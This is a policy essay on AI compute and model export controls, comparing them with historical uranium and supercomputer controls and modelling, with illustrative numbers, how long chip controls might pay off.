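The reason seems to have been safety more than rivalry. The trigger appears to have been a "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), a ChinaTalk interview with the former White House official Chris McGuire. Schneider said the facts were still unclear.

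The legal basis was weak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, first objects that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. The deemed-export rules on sharing technology with foreigners also require a "release" of technology or source code, and people who use Fable see its answers but never its weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

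The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers (distillation), so access amounts to a slow release of the model. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the rules don't count sharing the finished program as a deemed export. This argument is good on what the regulations cover but weaker on whether they should cover access, because Anthropic has reported distillation involving millions of exchanges.

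A company sued on June 23. The Commerce Department let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners and dropped the license requirement entirely in a letter dated June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The lasting rule BIS wrote that November restricted chips instead of models.

McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, complained that Canadians had lost access to American models while the chips used to make such models could still reach China through loopholes. He thought a long lead over China would give Washington time to write careful rules for its own companies. He also pointed out that access controls work only on companies within American jurisdiction. If Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by six to 12 months, blocking access delays a determined user by about that long.

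On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but lets foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

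The draft suggests that Beijing wants to guard the knowledge of how to build and run these systems more than the use of finished ones. Including computing clusters makes sense because Chinese engineers have had to link large numbers of weaker chips. The open-source exemption protects the free models that have won users abroad for Chinese developers. But Beijing has used export limits on rare earths as a bargaining tool before, so this list may partly serve the same purpose.

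Restricting foreign access to AI models extends the belief in compute to the models that compute produces. The American attempt went badly mostly because Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, a problem that doesn't arise when BIS licenses a shipment of chips.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, who questioned China's supposed advantage in data in 2019, rejects much of the framework behind all these policies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity only after businesses throughout the economy have reorganized around them, which takes decades. In his account, the country that gains most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology, even if another country invented it. Many theories of how great powers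 rise hold instead that a country gets ahead by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits before others catch up.

Ding's evidence is historical. In the late 19th century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading industrial economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, partly because computers spread more widely through the American economy. These are only a few cases, and the countries differed in other ways too, such as America's huge home market and Japan's financial crash.

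Diffusion could outweigh having a better model. Suppose one country's AI makes each worker who uses it 20 percent more productive, and 20 percent of workers use it. Its economy gains about 4 percent. A rival's weaker AI adds 15 percent, but half the rival's workers use it, so the rival gains 7.5 percent.

It is hard to say which country is ahead in adoption. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate draws on its own products, so it may miss people who use Chinese apps. Neither source measures how much work people do with AI, which matters more for Ding's theory.

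In factories China looks stronger. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000. Most of these robots are not AI in the way language models are, but factories used to automating may adopt AI more readily. But Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and Matt Sheehan's 2019 comparison, in which American hospitals and companies were far ahead in digitizing their records, supports that view. Both judgments predate the recent push by Chinese companies and officials.

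When the IEA surveyed energy companies, it found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI, which is some evidence for the mechanism in Ding's theory. The agency also describes a race to apply AI across the economy, separate from the race to build stronger models, and sees China as particularly focused on applying AI.

The Chinese and US governments have both accepted the idea that adoption is a bottleneck. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, described "limited and slow adoption" as holding back AI's benefits and proposed places where companies could test AI under lighter regulation. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so officials believed that both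 adoption and compute mattered.

The two beliefs imply different values for a short lead. If AI spreads the way electricity did, a seven-month lag between the best American and Chinese models hardly matters, and controls meant to keep Chinese laboratories from training the best models would gain the United States little. Controls that limit how many models China can run might still matter, because adoption also requires compute.

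AI agents, unlike electric motors, may also be able to do some of the work of adapting businesses to the new technology. If so, a country with more chips could make up for a shortage of engineers by running more agents, and diffusion would depend more on compute than Ding expects. But the energy companies in the agency's survey still needed people with the skills.

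## What past errors about the key input imply for compute policy

Officials who restrict chip exports to China are betting that, for some years, China will keep needing those chips and will not find another way to get them. The American government made similar bets in the 1940s, when it joined Britain in trying to buy up the world's uranium, and in the 1990s, when it limited exports of supercomputers. Both inputs mattered, and the government did have power over their supply, but officials misjudged how long that power would last.

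### Cornering uranium

Before the Second World War, industry used uranium mainly as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted enough uranium for American bombs and wanted other countries to have as little as possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff read tens of thousands of documents about ore and gathered information on more than 50 countries. In 1944 the American and British governments formed the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. The Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account so that Congress would not notice. Belgium, which ruled the Congo, promised the trust the output of the Shinkolobwe mine. Belgium also agreed to control its ore "for the protection of civilization",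 according to the text of the agreement in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, reported the results that December to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war.

| What Groves counted | Share held by the trust's countries | Rest held by |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | Not stated |
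| Large, lower-grade deposits ready for early development | 60% | Sweden |
| Low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, ignoring cost | 35% | Soviet Union and Argentina |

People remember the first row of the table. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, reports it as 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but Groves was describing current output. The last row was a better guide to what a determined rival could obtain. Groves thought the Soviet Union would probably be unable to use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded."

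Stalin ignored them. He forced the economy to serve the bomb project while civilians went short, took uranium ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent geologists across the Soviet Union to find more. By 1948 Soviet mines produced enough ore for enrichment on an industrial scale. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb, just over four years after the first American test.

Groves had expected a much longer monopoly. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In June 1948, according to War on the Rocks, he wrote in a magazine that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with the complete American blueprints.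 They tested one 14 months later. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came much closer in 1946, when they guessed that it would take five years.

The people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates of how long the American monopoly would last. Groves was one of the few who knew how much of the uranium supply he had cornered, and he also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Cornering the supply did some good. Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that most slowed the Soviet project, and the trust also secured ore for American bombs. The mistake was to treat a delay as a monopoly that would last 10 or 20 years.

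Like Groves's 97 percent, the figures that show American strength in chips are shares of current output. TSMC has 90 percent of advanced contract manufacturing, and Nvidia has 90 percent of data-center AI chips. These figures don't show what China could make if its government spent without regard to cost. But chips are harder to obtain than uranium ore, which only has to be found and dug up. An advanced lithography machine depends on a great deal of accumulated know-how, and China's spending has not yet produced a substitute.

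### Supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2006

Export limits on computers are a closer parallel, because officials had to write a number into a rule and then keep it up to date. They measured a computer's performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a license to export computers above the limit. Most of the figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

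| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The licensing limit rose 974-fold in ten years because computers were improving so fast that ordinary machines kept exceeding it. In 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed at which Washington required licenses in 1992.

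Technology did not clearly force every increase. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford study that predicted machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable worldwide by 1997. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress.) GAO's auditors doubted the prediction. In GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a related review, they concluded that China, Russia and similar countries could not freely buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

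The evidence for the 2002 increase was worse. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early that year. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would make them. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Commerce Department officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

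Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several weaker computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000, and called the system of controls "ineffective". But officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building it, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

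The same argument has come up again over AI chips. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations that combining many weaker chips in a data center could make up for not having the best ones. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, agreed in principle but said Huawei could not make nearly enough of the weaker chips.

The unit, MTOPS, was also becoming outdated. It depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and memory. According to the Commerce Department's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), BIS replaced it on April 24, 2006, with a formula measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The new limit was 0.75. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that auditors could not determine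 why officials had chosen that number over others, because nobody had recorded the steps. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would not have needed a license under the new limit.

BIS's current measure, TPP, also doesn't account for memory, which helped Nvidia design the H20. BIS now considers sales to China case by case for chips well above the 2022 limit, but that change came from trade policy, and sellers still need a license. The computers that exceeded the old limits were ordinary goods that many companies mass-produced, whereas no store-bought laptop matches a data-center AI chip. The supercomputer precedent is therefore a reason to expect limits to go out of date, but perhaps more slowly than in the 1990s.

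### Four ways to misjudge an input

People have been wrong about uranium, supercomputers, data and talent in different ways, and the belief that compute is the key input is more likely to be wrong in some of those ways than in others.

One past error was to assume that the next technique would need what the current one needs. Companies in the 2010s needed customers to label their examples, and Kai-Fu Lee assumed in his forecasts that this would continue. Officials wrote the supercomputer rules for stand-alone machines just as users were learning to link small ones. They designed the first chip controls around training, so the rules were based on chips' arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. Models that reason at length before answering also need fast memory, and the rules took some time to reflect that.

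Compute has remained important through changes in technique more consistently than data has. After 2020, developers changed the balance between model size and the amount of training text, then turned to reinforcement learning, and then to longer reasoning. At each step, the best use of chips changed and demand for them grew.

A second mistake is to measure an input by whatever is easy to count. Lee multiplied users by transactions, analysts of talent compared numbers of doctorates, and officials added up theoretical operations. Counting training FLOP has the same weakness, since DeepMind trained Chinchilla and the weaker Gopher with about the same number. Officials will keep making this mistake, because a rule needs a quantity that inspectors can check, and quality is hard to check.

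People also mistake current limits for lasting ones, as Groves did with uranium. In 2018, an estimate that only 22,000 people could do AI research made the scarcity look like a long-term American advantage, but China then trained its own researchers. When BIS tried to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers, SMIC reached 7 nanometers by exposing each complex pattern in several simpler steps on older machines. As CSIS points out, TSMC had already made its early 7-nanometer chips this way. Officials could have anticipated the workaround by asking how existing techniques might defeat the rule.

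Finally, people favor the input they control or profit from. Gordin notes that the new US Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later. Engineers like Groves thought the secret of the bomb was the industrial plant, and physicists thought it was physics. Lee invested in Chinese companies that held data. McGuire told Mallaby that the White House group considered chips important partly because the United States could control them. That control is a good reason to choose chips as a lever, but it isn't evidence that chips decide who leads.

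Nvidia profits if officials believe that export controls fail, and Anthropic may gain if they believe that the controls work. These interests are reasons to check both companies' claims more carefully, but either company could still be right.

The most dangerous of these mistakes for compute policy is assuming that a current limit will last. Export controls are useful only while China can't make the chips, replace them or get around the controls, and all three could change.

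### Will compute go the same way?

Analysts were wrong about data and then about talent, but those errors do not by themselves show that they are wrong about compute. Falling costs do give some reason to doubt them, because better methods keep getting more out of a fixed amount of compute.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons why chips won't be a permanent chokepoint: smuggling, more efficient methods, and the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy. James Lewis goes further in *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA. He expects chip controls to produce a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry, and lists earlier cases in which American controls created competitors. After the United States blocked exports of satellites with American parts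 to China, Europe subsidized its own component makers. Turkey built its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any.

Lewis concedes a few successes, such as keeping jet-engine know-how from rivals, but most of his examples are failures. This is a problem for the whole argument because analysts remember the inputs that stopped mattering but don't keep track of those that stayed scarce for as long as people expected.

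A little arithmetic shows how thin the record is. For someone who knows nothing else about a type of event, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will fail as

(failures + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of the chance that the belief about compute will also fail. If data and talent count as two failures in two cases, the estimate is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. Adding uranium and supercomputers as failures makes it 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, and then adding one success makes it 5 ÷ 7, or 71 percent. The rule assumes that the cases are alike and were not picked for their outcomes, and neither is true here. Counting talent as a failure is also generous to the argument, because skilled people still matter a great deal and only the hope that the United States could keep them from a rival failed.

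The obvious candidate for successful export controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more doubtful. The West kept its technological lead, and in 1978 a Pentagon official credited controls on electronics with contributing to a lead of two to five years. But the CIA soon revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

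By that account, the Soviet Union was backward probably mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it did get. In 1987 American analysts discovered quiet new propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators traced them to machinery that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The Soviet Union could use such machines for submarines, but it rarely spread new technology through its industry. China's companies are much better at spreading new technology, so CoCom may have worked for a reason that does not apply to China.

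Unlike the belief in data, the belief in compute is supported by a risky forecast that held. The White House group bet that more compute would keep producing much more capable models when GPT-3 was the main large example. Lee also gave dates, but his forecast about leading models failed.

Ben Buchanan, assessing his own forecast, told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years. The record is less clear-cut, since the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved for almost three of those years. But developers have kept buying many times more chips, and models have become far more capable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that a training run could need millions by 2030.

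That forecast was about what compute does for the developer who has it. The evidence that withholding compute keeps a rival far behind is weaker. Mallaby recalled the head of a major laboratory telling him that it did not matter if the controls leaked, because slowing China for three or four years would be enough to win. The controls passed their fourth anniversary in October 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

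Past errors are therefore a poor reason to think that compute will soon stop mattering, but a better reason to doubt predictions of how long an advantage in it will last. Groves was right that uranium was important but wrong about how scarce it was. The officials who limited supercomputer exports knew that fast machines had military uses, but they revised their limit seven times from 1993 to 2002.

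### Do the controls pay off either way?

McGuire argues that, despite this uncertainty, "the return on investment from this policy is very positive, no matter what." Buchanan called the controls "robustly good". If they are right, the case for the controls depends little on how long compute remains the bottleneck.

A small calculation shows what has to be true for that. Nobody has measured the benefits and costs, so **all the numbers here are invented**. Say that compute "binds" when a shortage of chips really does hold China back. Suppose that the controls are worth 10 a year to the United States if compute binds and nothing if it doesn't, and that they cost 3 a year either way in lost sales, enforcement and quarrels with allies. If p is the chance that compute binds, the expected gain in a year is

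10 × p − 3

This is positive when p is above 30 percent. Suppose p starts at 80 percent and falls by 15 percent of its value each year as China makes more chips and finds methods that need fewer.

| Year | Chance that compute binds | Expected gain that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 68% | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 58% | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.9 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2 | 14.7 |
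| 6 | 35% | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.02 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 25.6% | −0.4 | 14.8 |

The controls bring a net gain for seven years, and more than three-quarters of it comes in the first three. If the government never lifts the controls, later losses cancel the whole gain by the seventeenth year. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing only one in each row.

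| Change to the example | Years for which the controls pay |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Chance falls by 30% of itself each year | 3 |
| Chance falls by 5% of itself each year | 20 |
| Chance starts at 50% | 4 |
| Cost is 5 a year | 3 |
| Cost starts at 3 and grows 10% a year | 4 |
| Benefit starts at 10 and grows 10% a year | 15 |
| Controls are worth 2 a year even when compute doesn't bind | 12 |

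McGuire's claim that the controls are worthwhile "no matter what" is true only if they are worth at least 3 a year when compute isn't the limiting input. They might be, because chips also help with code-breaking and nuclear weapons modeling, as Buchanan argues in defending them. But a government needs far fewer chips for those tasks than a company needs to serve hundreds of millions of users, and smugglers could probably supply that many. The claim that the controls were a good bet in 2022 is much easier to defend than the claim that they are worthwhile in every case.

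The row with a growing benefit is closest to McGuire's view of the policy. He compares it to boiling a frog, because each new generation of models needs more chips and so the same shortage hurts more. In the example, the controls stay worthwhile indefinitely if the benefit grows by more than about 18 percent a year, which is enough to offset the falling chance that compute is the limiting input. Chatham House's analysis implies that adaptation will reduce that chance faster than the benefit grows. Neither side has measured either rate, and they disagree mostly about which is larger.

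The cost of controls may also grow over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* found that CoCom's list expanded, partly because officials could not separate the Soviet military from the rest of the economy. In 1976 a Pentagon-sponsored study, the Bucy Report, argued for controlling even computers in commercial use, because they improved the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets for advanced technology. Each expansion costs allied companies more sales and gives them more reason to cheat. American controls on chips have likewise spread from processors to memory, chipmaking machines and rented data centers.

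Some costs also continue after a government lifts the controls. If the controls speed up a Chinese chip industry that keeps costing American companies 1 a year after year seven, the entire gain of 15.2 is gone about 15 years later. Lewis's satellite and drone cases are examples of such lasting costs. But even a short delay could be worth far more than the value in the table if the United States used the time well. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute gives a country time and earns "zero points" if the country wastes it.

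### Designing rules that may rest on a mistake

Officials have to set compute policy before they know how long compute will matter, but they can write rules that do less damage if they guess wrong.

**Review dates.** In the example, lifting the controls two years too early loses 0.6, and lifting them two years too late loses 1.3. The controls need a review date, but it doesn't have to be exact. The supercomputer rules show why a government may not end controls on its own. A 1998 law required the president to justify each change to the limit, but not to justify leaving it alone. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favored ending the controls but kept them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. Today's export-control law, passed in 2018, gives the president authority with no expiration date. If a rule lapsed after,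 say, three years unless BIS published evidence for renewing it, officials would have to justify keeping a limit as well as changing it.

A fixed chip threshold eventually covers ordinary goods as chips improve. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, calls for clearer definitions and thresholds that adapt to the industry. One way is to tie the limit to the best product on sale. A limit set at a quarter of the best American chip's TPP would have been about 4,000 when that chip was the H100 and nearly 10,000 when it was the B200. This keeps a rival the same relative distance behind while its absolute capability grows. It suits a government that wants to keep its lead, but not one that fears a particular weapon. A safety threshold may instead have to fall as methods improve.

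Someone also has to check the evidence for each change. The companies that wanted a higher supercomputer limit supplied the forecast that justified it, and nine of the ten manufacturers the forecast relied on were not making the machine. American regulations already provided for a formal study of foreign supply, but Commerce didn't conduct one. The speed of each change matters too. Under the 1998 law, a new threshold for notifying the government of exports could not take effect until six months after the president's report. Limits were doubling about once a year, which is a rise of roughly 40 percent in six months.

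**Stated signs of failure.** When Chinese laboratories do well, critics conclude that the export controls have failed and supporters conclude that BIS should close the loopholes. Both camps read DeepSeek's R1 this way, and no result would have counted against either view. Gordin describes a similar vagueness in forecasts of a Soviet bomb. Forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a way of delivering bombs, and so the estimate was still five years in 1947 and 1949, as it had been in 1945.

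Officials could avoid this by writing down in advance what would change their minds. Several baselines already exist, such as the average lag of Chinese models and Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time if the United States doesn't sell it many chips. It should count against the policy if Chinese companies are still training such models in 2029 on compute they did not smuggle or rent, and in its favor if the average lag grows to 18 months.

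**Compute rules are harder to evade when any one of several triggers is enough.** Under the 2022 chip rule, a chip needed a license only if it reached both of two limits, so Nvidia got around the rule by changing one feature, link speed. The 2023 rule had two tests, either of which was enough, and was harder to design around. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if he were starting again he would have used performance density in 2022 and acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule on data centers adds up all the chips at linked sites, which deals with the clustering that defeated MTOPS. In safety law, the European Commission has a second trigger because it can designate models below its threshold.

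Chatham House would add controls beyond the hardware by limiting the queries users can run and checking who rents computing power. It argues that a rival would find it much harder to evade all of these at once. That is plausible for models that stay on a company's servers, but limits on queries do not affect anyone who has downloaded a model's weights. Adding triggers also means that more harmless products need a license. CoCom's experience suggests that broad lists get weaker enforcement, so a government adding a trigger should also ask which old one it can drop.

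**Past errors are a reason for caution over steps that are hard to undo.** The United States can tighten a license rule within weeks, but it can't take back chips that have already been sold. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term, and those chips will keep working if Washington reverses its policy. Buyers can also use chips in ways the seller didn't intend. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reported that Tencent had installed H20s, which Nvidia had optimized for running models, in a facility used to train a large model.

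Refusing to sell can also be hard to reverse. When Washington allowed the H20 back into China in 2025, Beijing restricted imports, and in 2026 it left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if American law allows it.

Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips, at least in theory. McGuire told Mallaby that there had once been a case for letting Chinese companies use American cloud services, because the United States could shut off their access at any time, whereas a halt to chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect. Mallaby asked whether a provider could do this if it didn't know which accounts were Chinese, and McGuire admitted that it was "certainly complicated". A government that wants to be able to cut off customers would first have to require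 cloud companies to identify them.
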